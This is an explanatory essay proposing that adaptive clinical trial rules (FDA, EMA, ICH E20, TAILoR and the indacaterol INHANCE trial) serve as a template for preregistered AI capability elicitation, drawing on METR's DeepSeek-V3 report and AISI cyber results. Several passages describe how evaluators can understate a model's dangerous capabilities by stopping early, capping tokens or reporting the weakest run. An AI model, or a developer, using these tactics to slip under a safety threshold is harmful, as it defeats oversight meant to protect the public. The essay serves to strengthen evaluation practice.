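# Adaptive clinical trial designs as a template for preregistered AI capability elicitation

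## Why capability tests need both a fixed plan and room to change

An adaptive clinical trial is a drug trial that investigators may change while it runs, following rules they wrote before it began. They may drop a dose, enrol more patients or narrow the group they recruit. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, also have to change their methods during testing, because a model's score depends heavily on how they run it. They have no settled rules for making these changes, and it is an open question whether they could use the ones from clinical trials.

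When a model fails most of the tasks in a capability test, the testers can publish the score, or they can suspect their own set-up, improve the software around the model and run the tasks again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, faced roughly this choice with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) reports that METR's basic software, which worked well for most frontier models, did not bring out what DeepSeek-V3 could do. METR therefore switched to a more elaborate program called Triframe. At each turn, the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and scored all six. Triframe then ran the command with the highest average score. Performance rose significantly, and DeepSeek-V3 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about half an hour.

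Then METR stopped, having spent less time on this model than on others. Its report offers two guesses about what more work would have done, and they are hard to reconcile. Early on, METR speculates that much more effort, such as further training to make the model a better agent, would not significantly change the results. Later it speculates that basic training of that kind could significantly raise the model's abilities as an agent. Either guess might be right, and METR concedes that nobody can prove a technique of this sort cannot be improved. METR has no affiliation with DeepSeek and no obvious reason to want a low score. A developer with a launch date might have such a reason, which would make its decision to stop harder to trust.

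### What testers do to raise a score, and what hangs on it

METR was doing capability elicitation, which is work done after training to bring out a model's best performance on a task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, defines the term slightly more loosely in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under that definition, the aim is the level of performance the question calls for, which need not be the maximum. For dangerous abilities, the relevant level is usually near the maximum, since a determined attacker will not settle for the default settings.

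Ordinary elicitation methods range from those that take few resources to those that take many. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several. Testers can write a prompt that tells the model to break the problem into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or internet access, or let it produce several answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, such as Triframe, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it more on a narrower set of data or tasks. OpenAI's rule, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, gives the public release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model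 too.

Testers also decide how long a model may work, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. METR limited DeepSeek-V3 to 2 million, though it was an older model and most of the tasks were shorter. A tester who set that limit for "The Last Ones" would have recorded a failure every time and learned very little about the models.

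These choices matter because developers use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The frameworks address very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. When its models approached the framework's "high" threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans to strengthen safeguards, test more widely and add security controls. Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially revised that policy in February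 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this type.

A test that underestimates a model's capability can result in a needed safeguard not being applied. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced jointly with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger token budget alone could put the model over a threshold.

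### Why a plan on file helps

The obvious remedy, letting testers improve their methods until they are satisfied, runs into an old problem in science, because an analyst who picks the method after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. Suppose an analyst compares a useless drug with a placebo on twenty unrelated outcomes, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking like a success through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the analyst reports only that one and leaves out the other nineteen, the drug will appear to work.

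Researchers call this selective reporting, or p-hacking when the analyst keeps adjusting the analysis until the result is statistically significant. The usual defence is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped study plan before they collect the data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose this practice for AI evaluations, with a plan that covers the hypotheses, the methods and the analysis. Researchers can still depart from the plan or explore the data afterwards, but readers can compare the plan with the paper and see where they did.

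Carro and colleagues compare AI developers to drug companies, whose incentives led them to hide or play down evidence that a product did not work. They point out that AI developers have a similar incentive to make their systems look good, for instance by reporting only the benchmarks on which a system does well. In a dangerous-capability test, though, a developer who wants to look safe benefits when the model scores low.

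Testers who choose which run to report can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any given task, whichever of ten scaffolds it runs in, and the testers run each scaffold once on fifty tasks. By luck alone, the best of the ten runs will score about 29% on average, and the worst about 12%. A company selling a coding assistant would like to quote the 29%. A company hoping to stay under a threshold of 15% could quote the 12%, and an outsider who saw only that run would have no grounds to object.

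Testers can partly guard against lucky picks by tuning the elicitation on development tasks and taking the final measurement on held-out tasks, kept unseen until then. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists failing to separate the two among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR kept them separate for its general tasks. But held-out tasks don't prevent testers from stopping too soon. If testers try one weak scaffold and then measure it on fresh tasks, the score will be accurate for that scaffold but will understate what the model can do.

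### Too rigid or too loose

A capability test's need for a fixed plan can conflict with its need for room to change. Had METR committed to its basic scaffold and kept to it, it would have published a lower figure for DeepSeek-V3, and nobody could have faulted its discipline. A fully fixed protocol measures a model using only the methods its designers thought of beforehand. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that fixed budgets can increasingly understate capability as models advance. If so, a protocol that was fair to last year's models may underestimate this year's, and testers will find out only by departing from it.

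A free search avoids that trap, but outsiders can't audit the result because they see only the final score, not how many scaffolds the testers tried or why they stopped. Good records help, and the International Network's guide asks evaluators to record what they changed in each iteration, why, and what effect it had. But a record made along the way doesn't constrain the decision to stop, and the person explaining that decision may be the one who wanted to stop.

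Testers can't preregister the greatest possible effort, because effort has no upper limit. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by the same absolute amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. A single run at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, but that adds up over many tasks, repeats and scaffolds, so testers have to stop somewhere.

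Ordinary preregistration does not settle where a test plan should allow changes. It exposes departures from the plan, so it works well against an analyst who changes methods to get a better answer. It does not catch a developer who preregisters one mediocre scaffold, runs it and stops, because that developer has followed the plan.

### Fixing the rule instead of the method

Medical statisticians have worked on a related problem for decades. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) describes a traditional trial as one in which investigators design the study, carry it out as designed and then analyse the data. In an adaptive design, investigators also look at the data at scheduled points during the trial and may then change the trial, but only in ways they have already specified. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline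 for such trials, includes "pre-planned opportunities" for change in its definition of an adaptive design.

TAILoR, a simple adaptive trial, tested whether telmisartan could reduce insulin resistance in people taking HIV drugs. The investigators did not know which dose to use, so they began with three doses and a control group. They planned one interim analysis, an analysis made while the trial is still running, for when they had results from half of the maximum of 336 patients. The two lower doses looked unpromising in that analysis, so the investigators stopped both and continued with the highest dose and the control. The rule that sets what investigators do next based on the interim results is called the adaptation rule. *Clinical Trial Simulation* explains that writing this rule at the design stage lets investigators work out, much of it by computer, how the changes will affect the rates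 of false positives and false negatives. Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials*, stress that designers rigorously simulate the rules before the first patient enrols.

Adaptive trials are at least as strict as traditional ones, in which investigators often make ad hoc changes, such as altering who is eligible. Pallmann and colleagues recommend a stricter arrangement for adaptive trials. If the interim data trigger a planned change, the investigators need no further permission, because everyone agreed to it at the start. The trial's steering committee must approve any unplanned change.

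Following the rule can be slower than having a sensible person watch the results and decide. In a leukaemia trial that Pallmann and colleagues describe, the design shifted patients away from treatments that were doing badly, and the trial ended after 34 patients out of a possible 75. They think recruitment might have stopped at around the 26th patient. The investigators accepted some inefficiency so that others could check their decisions.

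The null hypothesis is the claim, usually of no effect, that a study tries to reject. In TAILoR, it was that telmisartan reduces insulin resistance no more than the control does. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so TAILoR's investigators would have made one if they had declared a useless dose effective. Extra looks at the data create extra chances of making that error by luck. *Adaptive clinical trial designs for European marketing authorization* quotes the European Medicines Agency's definition of an adaptive design, which requires full control of the type I error. Some changes don't add to this risk. The investigators in CARISA, a trial of an angina drug, raised their recruitment target from 577 to 810 when patients' results varied more than expected. They didn't know who had received the drug, so they could not have used the change to steer the trial towards a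 favourable answer.

Trial statisticians also separate exploratory from confirmatory work. In an exploratory study, investigators look for something to test. For example, a tester might try five scaffolds on development tasks to see which suits a new model. A confirmatory study tests a stated claim and supports a decision, as when the tester runs the chosen scaffold on held-out tasks to check the claim that the model falls below a threshold. An adaptive design can combine both in one study, provided the investigators say beforehand how they will move from exploring to confirming.

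The choice of which error to guard against does not carry over so easily from drug trials. In a drug trial, a type I error can put a useless medicine on the market. In a dangerous-capability test, the more serious mistake is to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold when good elicitation would show that it is not. Testers who borrowed the statistics unchanged would be controlling the wrong error. They would have to reverse the null hypothesis and presume the model is over the threshold until the results showed otherwise. The adaptation rule would also have to change. TAILoR's investigators dropped the doses that looked weak at the interim analysis, but a weak interim result in a capability test is a reason to try harder to elicit the capability.

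## What the FDA, EMA and ICH documents require of an adaptive trial

Drug companies planning an adaptive trial work from three main regulatory documents, none of which is law. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the oldest, a reflection paper, in 2007. A reflection paper sets out the agency's thinking on a subject and ranks below its guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* in 2019. That document contains recommendations, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statutes. The recommendations still carry weight because the FDA also decides whether the company can sell the drug.

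The newest and fullest document is the draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. ICH first proposed the guideline in November 2019, according to *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025). Speaking for the drafting group in *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design*, Petavy and Rerhou Rantell (2025) explained that companies could not easily plan one set of adaptive trials for several regions without a shared view among regulators. The ICH assembly endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025, and it went out for public comment.

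E20 is probably still a draft. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one guideline that the assembly finalized in June 2026, an annex on good clinical practice. The assembly met again in Prague that November and adopted a guideline on stability testing, as RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports. The meeting notice on GMP Publishing's *ICH* page mentions that guideline "among other things" but doesn't name E20, so it is unconfirmed whether E20's status changed. The American and European documents remain valid until ICH adopts a final text. The E20 draft has a gap on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's data with prior evidence. ICH's members had not fully agreed on them.

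### Planned changes and other changes

ICH defines an adaptive design as one whose protocol describes the possible modifications before the trial begins. The FDA's definition sets a slightly later deadline, requiring the plan to exist before anyone compares the treatment groups' results, but in nearly all cases the FDA also wants the plan in the protocol from the start. The EMA's older definition includes full control of the type I error, so a carefully planned trial with an inflated error rate would not count as adaptive. ICH and the FDA make error control a separate requirement.

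ICH's definition excludes two kinds of change that people might casually call adaptive. One is an unplanned change, such as an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising interim result. The FDA strongly discourages companies from making such changes without meeting the agency first, unless patients' safety is at stake. The other is a change based entirely on information from outside the trial, such as a safety problem in a different study. The FDA will often accept this because it does not affect the statistics. But if the company has seen its own interim results, nobody can be sure that the outside information was the real reason for the change.

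Capability testers could easily face the same difficulty. Suppose a university group publishes a much better scaffold halfway through a developer's tests. The developer could switch without raising suspicion if its testers had not yet seen their scores. If they had seen the scores, an outsider could not tell whether they adopted or rejected the scaffold because of its likely effect on the result.

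### ICH's five principles

ICH first considers the trial's place in the development programme. It wants companies to do most of their searching in earlier, exploratory trials and to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in the confirmatory one. If a company has already tested a range of doses and can't decide between two, it may reasonably take both into a confirmatory trial and choose at an interim analysis. If it skipped the earlier trial, the two doses may both be wrong, and an elaborate adaptive design will not correct that.

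Planning is the second principle. ICH and the FDA ask for much the same things on paper before the trial starts:

- The number of interim analyses and their timing, usually as a count of patients or of events such as deaths.
- The type of adaptation, with every option the trial could end up taking.
- The anticipated adaptation rule. If the trial may grow, this includes the formula for the new size and the smallest and largest sizes allowed.
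- The statistical methods for the interim and final analyses.
- The people who will run the interim analyses, see the results and recommend changes, and what they may tell everyone else.
- The reasons for adapting at all, and how the design performs against alternatives.

PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial that the FDA uses as an example, had three planned looks at the data, after a third, a half and two-thirds of the expected events. At the third look, the new drug's advantage crossed the plan's boundary for stopping early, and the trial stopped.

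ICH also wants the plan to define each estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A trial that may choose among doses or patient groups has a different estimand for each choice, and ICH expects the plan to define all of them fully in advance. Similarly, an AI model's success rate with a basic scaffold and its success rate after fine-tuning are different quantities. If a capability testing plan allows testers to move from one to the other, it should state which one they will compare with the capability threshold.

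The third principle is to limit the chance of a wrong conclusion, above all the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Suppose a company analyses a trial halfway through and again at the end, each time using the conventional one-sided test with a 2.5% risk of a type I error. If the drug is useless, the chance that at least one test is positive is about 4.2%. It would be just under 5% if the tests were independent, but the second reuses the data from the first. The company therefore has to make each test harder to pass. Two standard methods keep the total risk at 2.5%. Pocock's allows a risk of about 1.5% at each analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's allows about 0.3% at the halfway analysis and about 2.4% at the end, so a trial stops early only on very persuasive results.

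Repeated testing is the most visible source of error, but other adaptations can also raise the false positive rate. A company that looks at its results halfway and continues with whichever patient group is doing better will exceed a 2.5% false positive rate if it analyses the data in the ordinary way. Enlarging a trial after seeing the drug's apparent effect can more than double the rate. ICH also asks designers to consider false negatives. The trial should have adequate power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a drug that works, but the draft sets no figure for it.

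Reliable estimation comes fourth, because a trial can correctly conclude that a drug works and still exaggerate its effect. If investigators pick the treatment with the largest interim effect, they will on average overestimate that effect, because chance helps determine which treatment leads. The same bias arises when a trial stops early because the interim effect is large, and it affected the best of the ten scaffolds in the earlier example. ICH expects little or no bias in the main estimate and wants companies to use corrected methods where they exist. It also warns against interim analyses with too few patients, because the estimates are unstable and investigators may drop the better dose.

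The last principle, trial integrity, concerns how knowing interim results can change the way people run a trial. Doctors who hear halfway through that a drug looks weak may enrol fewer patients or try less hard to keep them in the trial. Nobody can correct for this afterwards, because the exact changes are unknown. ICH advises companies to compare the results and the types of patients enrolled before and after each adaptation, and to discuss any unexpected difference carefully.

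### The monitoring committee and what it may reveal

The main protection for trial integrity is the independent data monitoring committee, a group outside the sponsor (usually the drug company) that sees the interim results and recommends whether and how to adapt. ICH calls for a separate group of statisticians to run the interim analyses and write the committee's reports. The committee then sends its recommendation to people at the sponsor who do not work on the trial. Ideally, they learn only what to do, such as recruit 450 patients, and do not see the results. If the committee recommends stopping the trial, it may also share the key results so that the sponsor can decide whether to stop.

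Many trials already have a committee that monitors patient safety. The FDA allows sponsors to have this committee also adapt the trial, but thinks this may suit simple designs best. For complicated designs, a sponsor can set up a second committee. In either case, the FDA confines the members to carrying out a plan they discussed with the sponsor beforehand, and does not want them to search the results for other changes to make. The agency generally stays out of the planned decisions, and it leaves the minutes of the committee's closed meetings confidential until the trial ends, unless patients are at risk.

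Even a sponsor that follows the rules can learn about interim results from an instruction to change the trial's size. If the rule computes the new size from the drug's apparent effect, anyone who knows both the rule and the new size can work out the effect. ICH and the FDA suggest several remedies. Designers can allow only a few possible sizes, so that many different interim results lead to the same one. They can keep the exact formula out of the protocol and put it in a restricted document, such as the committee's charter. Participating hospitals can be told only that recruitment hasn't reached its target yet. A company can thus commit to a precise rule without publishing it during the trial, which may interest AI developers who worry about revealing their elicitation methods.

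Sponsors sometimes argue that their own staff need to see the results, for example to choose a dose on which years of later work will depend. ICH permits this if the company gives a compelling reason at the planning stage, limits how many people see the results and records who saw what. In capability testing the need would arise all the time, because testers improve a scaffold by reading the model's failures. It seems more practical to restrict access only to the held-out tasks. The testers would work freely on the development tasks, and someone else, perhaps one of the outside assessors whom some AI companies now admit, would hold the confirmatory scores and apply the rule.

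### When the committee may depart from the rule

Regulators want a clear adaptation rule in advance, but ICH calls it the "anticipated" rule and generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the committee departs from it. ICH gives the example of a two-dose trial in which the plan is to keep whichever dose works better. At the interim analysis, the doses work about equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A committee bound to the rule might have to continue with the higher dose because its results were slightly better.

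The analysis can remain valid after such a departure because the patients who enrol after the interim analysis are new. If the drug is useless, their results will be due to chance whatever the committee decided. The analysts fix the weight of each stage in advance, before combining the results, so the committee's choice does not raise the type I error rate. If the trial compares several doses, they must also correct for the extra chances of a false positive.

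Designers still write down the anticipated rule because they need it to calculate how the design is likely to perform and to check that the committee agrees with the rule. ICH also asks for the plan to list considerations that might justify departing from it. The rule must be followed strictly where the error-rate calculation assumes that it will be, as the table shows.

| Decision at the interim analysis | May the committee depart from the rule? | Reason |
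|---|---|---|
| Stop early because the drug works | No, it may stop only if the results cross the boundary | The boundary is what keeps the type I error at 2.5% |
| Futility stop under a nonbinding rule | Yes | The final test takes no credit for the stop, so continuing adds no type I error |
| Futility stop under a binding rule | No | The final test is easier to pass on the assumption that weak trials stop |
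| Choose a dose or patient group, or enlarge the trial, after comparing the groups | Usually, with suitable methods | Analysts weight and combine the stages as planned |
| Enlarge the trial using pooled data that ignore who got the drug | It should follow the exact rule | A departure would suggest that someone had seen the comparison |

A futility stop ends a trial early because it is unlikely to show a benefit. If a trial meets a binding futility rule and continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat it as having failed, whatever the final result. The FDA also limits changes to the dates of interim analyses. A company may add an analysis because recruitment is slow, but not because the last result came close to the boundary.

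The two documents differ somewhat on deviations from the planned rule. The FDA expects sponsors to specify the "specific algorithm" completely but acknowledges that committees might occasionally deviate from it. The ICH document, six years later, generally recommends methods that tolerate such deviations. Neither document allows the sponsor to improvise. After the trial, the sponsor must report whether the committee followed the anticipated rule, explain any deviation, and submit the minutes of the committee's discussions.

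The flexible approach looks attractive for capability elicitation because testers can't foresee every way in which a model might fail. However, it requires the data after the interim analysis to be new, and testers could easily break that condition. ICH discusses a similar problem in trials that track deaths or other events. Some patients enrol before the interim analysis and have their event after it, so the two stages overlap. If a committee uses early signs from those patients, it can raise the error rate. One of ICH's solutions is a fixed rule that relies only on the main outcome and allows no departures. Testers who ran the same tasks before and after changing the scaffold would have an even greater overlap, so they would need new tasks or a stricter rule.

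The regulators' relaxed attitude to futility stops would also be a mistake in a dangerous-capability test. A drug company that gives up on a weak drug gains no approval, but a developer that stops eliciting because the model looks weak gets the conclusion it may have wanted, that the model is below the threshold. Statistically, this is close to stopping a drug trial early for success, where regulators insist that sponsors keep to the boundary. Eliciting for longer than the rule requires would be harmless, provided the testers could not replace an earlier high score with a later low one.

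### Simulating the design

Before the trial starts, a company has to show the design's operating characteristics, meaning how often it would lead to right and wrong conclusions under stated assumptions. Statisticians can derive these on paper for simple designs, but for complicated ones they simulate the trial many times. To estimate the type I error rate, they simulate trials of a drug with no effect and count how often they would conclude that it works.

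When a trial's type I error rate is estimated by simulation, ICH suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions may be necessary for each set of assumptions, and the FDA considers 100,000 enough in most cases. The number follows from the margin of error in a simulated proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of repetitions. If p is 2.5%, the margin is about 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 repetitions. With 1,000 it is about 1 percentage point, too wide to distinguish 2.5% from 3.3%. The FDA sometimes accepts 10,000 repetitions, for instance when the company has simulated a very fine grid of assumptions and the estimated error rate stays below the limit throughout. Both ICH and the FDA accept fewer repetitions for estimating power and other properties.

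Running a simulation more times does not help if its assumptions are wrong. The FDA illustrates this with a trial in a cancer that kills half its patients within six months. The null hypothesis is that the drug and the placebo have the same two-year death rate, whatever that rate is. Doctors who know the disease might rule out any rate below 75%, and the statisticians could then simulate rates of 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%. If the false-positive rate stayed under 2.5% in every case, the FDA could accept the design. If half the placebo patients in the real trial were then alive at two years, the company would have to simulate again, because a 50% death rate is outside the range it had tested.

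ICH wants companies to justify the range with evidence and to include a familiar design, such as a fixed one, as a benchmark. They must document the random seeds and submit any custom code, and they should describe a few individual simulated trials to show how the rule behaves. An AI developer could supply all this with fairly little effort. Justifying the range would be harder, because the developer would have to assume how much each elicitation step might add to the score of a model that nobody has yet tested thoroughly. Drug companies can draw on earlier trials of similar patients, but a developer's best evidence would come from earlier models, which may respond differently to the same scaffold.

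### Looser rules for exploratory trials

Section 5.5 of the ICH draft relaxes several of these requirements for exploratory trials. The protocol may describe general principles for adapting the trial instead of a specific rule. ICH has in mind studies such as dose escalation, in which doctors raise the dose step by step and look for harm. A statistical model recommends the next dose, but the doctors may also notice milder side effects that the model does not include, and a rigid rule would force them to ignore these. The sponsor's own experts may also be more involved in the decisions, because choosing a dose can require expertise from several disciplines.

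ICH relaxes the rules for exploratory trials because one or more separate trials will usually check their findings. It still expects an exploratory trial to give reliable guidance for the decision that depends on it. A poorly chosen dose can cause the confirmatory trial that follows to fail or, the FDA adds, expose patients to needless toxicity.

Much ordinary elicitation would fit under section 5.5. A team adjusting prompts and scaffolds on development tasks could state its principles, such as examining the most common type of failure first and logging every attempt, without having to predict each change. But the exemption depends on a separate confirmatory test. ICH applies all five principles to any trial that a company may use to confirm that a drug works. By the same logic, a developer could not cite a low score from a loosely planned exploration as its reason for leaving out a safeguard.

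A good confirmatory test does not make up for poor exploration. A drug company that explores badly usually ends up with a failed trial, but an AI developer that explores badly and finds only a weak scaffold will pass, because the scaffold understates what the model can do. AI testers therefore have more reason than drug companies to set a minimum amount of exploration, even if they leave its details open.

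### The dispute over justification

In the draft E20 guideline, ICH asks for a "clear and compelling justification" of any adaptive design, including a comparison with non-adaptive alternatives. The EMA received 22 comments in its consultation on the draft, and *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the objections. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) praised much of the draft but called this requirement too strict. It argued that nobody knows all the right assumptions before a trial, or there would be no need for the trial. Companies use adaptive designs to deal with that uncertainty, EFPIA said, and should not be "constantly challenged" to defend them.

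A group from the European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians complained more specifically that justifying an adaptive design seemed to take far more effort than justifying a fixed one, even for something as routine as a futility analysis. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO) worried that smaller companies would struggle to develop several complete designs for comparison. It proposed that the effort should match the scale of the adaptation and that companies should mainly have to explain the design they chose.

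ICH had set out its reasons in the draft, before these comments arrived. An adaptive trial gives the sponsor more ways to leak results and requires special methods to avoid false positives and inflated estimates. If it stops early, it may also leave regulators with too little information about safety. ICH also sees a tension in the whole idea, because a confirmatory trial is supposed to test a settled claim, while an adaptive one leaves part of the claim open. The FDA notes that complicated designs usually need extensive simulation and discussion among its offices, which makes a short review deadline hard to meet.

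These are good reasons to examine a complicated design closely, but they are much weaker for a simple one. ICH partly concedes this when it writes that a carefully planned early stop, with an independent committee, may add "minimal uncertainty", yet it still asks for a compelling justification. ACRO's amendment would remove this mismatch with little downside. The FDA's 2019 guidance was already gentler in tone. It disclaimed any intention to require or restrict adaptive designs and left the final choice to the sponsor.

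An AI regulator borrowing these rules would have to decide whether the fixed or the adaptive design needs justification. ICH can treat the fixed trial as the safe default because statisticians understand its errors well, and because a drug does not usually become more effective when investigators find a better way to run the trial. A model's score, however, often rises with better elicitation, so a developer who proposes a fixed protocol for a dangerous-capability test should have to explain why its chosen scaffold and token budget are enough.

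## Dropping dose arms midway: the indacaterol trial

INHANCE tested indacaterol, an inhaled drug that Novartis developed for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term illness that narrows the airways. Drug companies usually look for the right dose in one trial and confirm that it works in another. Novartis did both in one two-stage trial and used a written rule to choose which doses went on to the second stage. The trial ran smoothly and the drug worked, but the FDA turned down the doses selected under the rule and later approved one that had been eliminated.

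### Seven groups and a look after two weeks

In stage one, patients took one of seven treatments for 14 days (Barnes, Pocock and colleagues, 2010, *Integrating indacaterol dose selection in a clinical study in COPD*). Four groups took indacaterol once a day, at 75, 150, 300 or 600 micrograms (µg), and a fifth took a placebo. The other two groups took established COPD drugs, one formoterol (12 µg twice a day) and the other tiotropium (18 µg once a day). Tiotropium was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was taking it.

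Barnes and colleagues evaluated 801 patients from this stage, but the interim analysis used slightly fewer. *An Overview of Adaptive Designs* reports that it took place after 770 patients had completed two weeks, and not all of them had usable results on both measures used in the analysis.

Those measures were versions of FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second. Trough FEV1, taken 24 hours after a dose, shows whether a once-daily drug lasts until the next one. FEV1 between one and four hours after a dose shows how well the drug works early on. The trial's main outcome was trough FEV1 at week 12, but the committee couldn't wait that long. Recruitment for the whole study took only six months, according to *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*, so a choice based on long-term results would have come too late to affect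 most patients.

### The written rule

*Using a DMC for dose selection in a phase IIb/III adaptive design* (Lawrence, 2016) describes the rule, which compared each dose's advantage over placebo with two thresholds. The trough threshold was the highest of three values: the smallest clinically important improvement, formoterol's advantage over placebo and tiotropium's advantage over placebo. The early threshold was the higher of the two established drugs' advantages in the first hours. The committee would use the table below to choose one dose and would also keep the next higher dose.

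| Interim result | Lower of the two doses to keep |
|---|---|
| At least one dose beats both bars | The lowest dose that does |
| One or more doses beat only the trough bar | Whichever of them is closest to the early bar |
| One or more doses beat only the early bar | Whichever of them is closest to the trough bar |
| One dose beats only the trough bar, another only the early bar | The one that beats the trough bar |
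| No dose beats either bar | The one closest to the trough bar |

The trough bar was 140 mL and the early bar was 220 mL. The four doses beat placebo on trough FEV1 by 150, 180, 210 and 200 mL, in order of increasing dose, so all of them cleared the trough bar. Barnes and colleagues report that 150 µg was the lowest dose to clear both bars. The 75 µg dose must therefore have missed the early bar, and it was eliminated for that reason alone. The committee kept 150 and 300 µg.

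The 75 and 150 µg doses differed by only 30 mL in trough FEV1. *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* estimates from the published confidence intervals that two standard errors were about 60 mL, so the difference was about one standard error, well within the range of chance. Any rule needs a cutoff, but this one separated two doses with barely distinguishable results.

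The rule also had no futility stop, because it always advanced two doses, even if none beat either bar. If only the 600 µg dose had qualified, there would have been no higher dose to pair it with. Lawrence advises sponsors to stress-test selection guidelines thoroughly, and a simulation would have quickly revealed these gaps.

### Who applied it

Novartis gave the choice of doses to an outside data monitoring committee and the interim analysis to an outside research company. A week before the meeting, an independent statistician sent the committee a report that labelled the treatments A, B, C and so on. The chair received the key to these labels separately, from the company that ran the randomisation system. Members of Novartis's trial team answered questions about the conduct of the trial in an open session, and the committee then discussed the results with the statistician in a closed session.

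The committee's charter also instructed members to weigh any sign of harm against the lung results. After reviewing the results, the committee held a telephone conference with two senior Novartis representatives. If the committee had followed the rule, the chair would tell them only which doses to continue. If something unexpected came up, such as no difference between doses or a failure of the established drugs, the committee could depart from the rule and discuss the unblinded results with them. Lawrence explains that such decisions may be complex and normally belong to the sponsor.

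That exception seems risky because it lets the sponsor see the results when the decision depends on judgement instead of the rule. Still, Novartis limited it to two people and wrote it down beforehand, and the committee did not need it. Barnes and colleagues found no safety signal at any dose and report that the sponsor, investigators and patients remained blinded to the results. Announcing the chosen doses revealed little, since the rule could produce only three pairs. The public did know the options, because the title of the trial's entry in the EU Clinical Trials Register (2007) lists the four doses and the plan to continue with two.

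### Stage two

Novartis stopped the 75 and 600 µg groups and the formoterol group. *Clinical trial design in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* explains that patients on the remaining treatments continued and that the investigators recruited more patients. *Once-daily bronchodilators for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (Donohue, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) reports on 1,683 patients treated for 26 weeks. At week 12, trough FEV1 was 180 mL higher than with placebo for both remaining doses of indacaterol and 140 mL higher for tiotropium.

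The result confirmed that the drug worked but gave little reason to prefer 300 µg to 150 µg. *Characterization of the bronchodilatory dose response to indacaterol*, a modelling paper from the company's programme, argues that the higher dose brought extra relief from symptoms such as breathlessness, particularly in patients with more severe disease. European Union regulators approved both doses.

### The FDA asks for lower doses

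Novartis had applied to the FDA in December 2008 to sell the same two doses. In October 2009 the agency declined to approve the application as it stood. It concluded that the doses were high and that the efficacy and safety data did not support them, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Revisits Old Issues for COPD Drug Indacaterol at Panel Review*. It asked Novartis to study lower doses and different dosing schedules, and to show that a higher dose had a meaningful advantage without unacceptable added risk.

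The agency had reason to want a low dose because indacaterol is a long-acting beta-agonist, a class of drugs that relax the airways but increase the risk of death from asthma. The approved label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, describes a study of salmeterol, another drug in the class, in which 13 of 13,176 asthma patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with 3 of 13,179 on placebo. Nobody had shown the same risk in COPD, but an FDA medical officer noticed a small upward trend in acute respiratory events as the dose of indacaterol rose from 75 to 300 µg.

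Novartis returned in October 2010 with six more studies in over 2,000 patients and now proposed doses of 75 and 150 µg. Two of the studies were ordinary dose-ranging trials, which compare several doses to find where the benefit levels off. Each tested 18.75, 37.5, 75 and 150 µg for two weeks, one in 511 people with asthma and the other in 552 with COPD. In the asthma trial, FEV1 on day 15 was 90, 110, 170 and 120 mL higher than with placebo, in order of increasing dose. In the COPD trial, the lowest dose did worse than the other three, which did not clearly differ by day 15.

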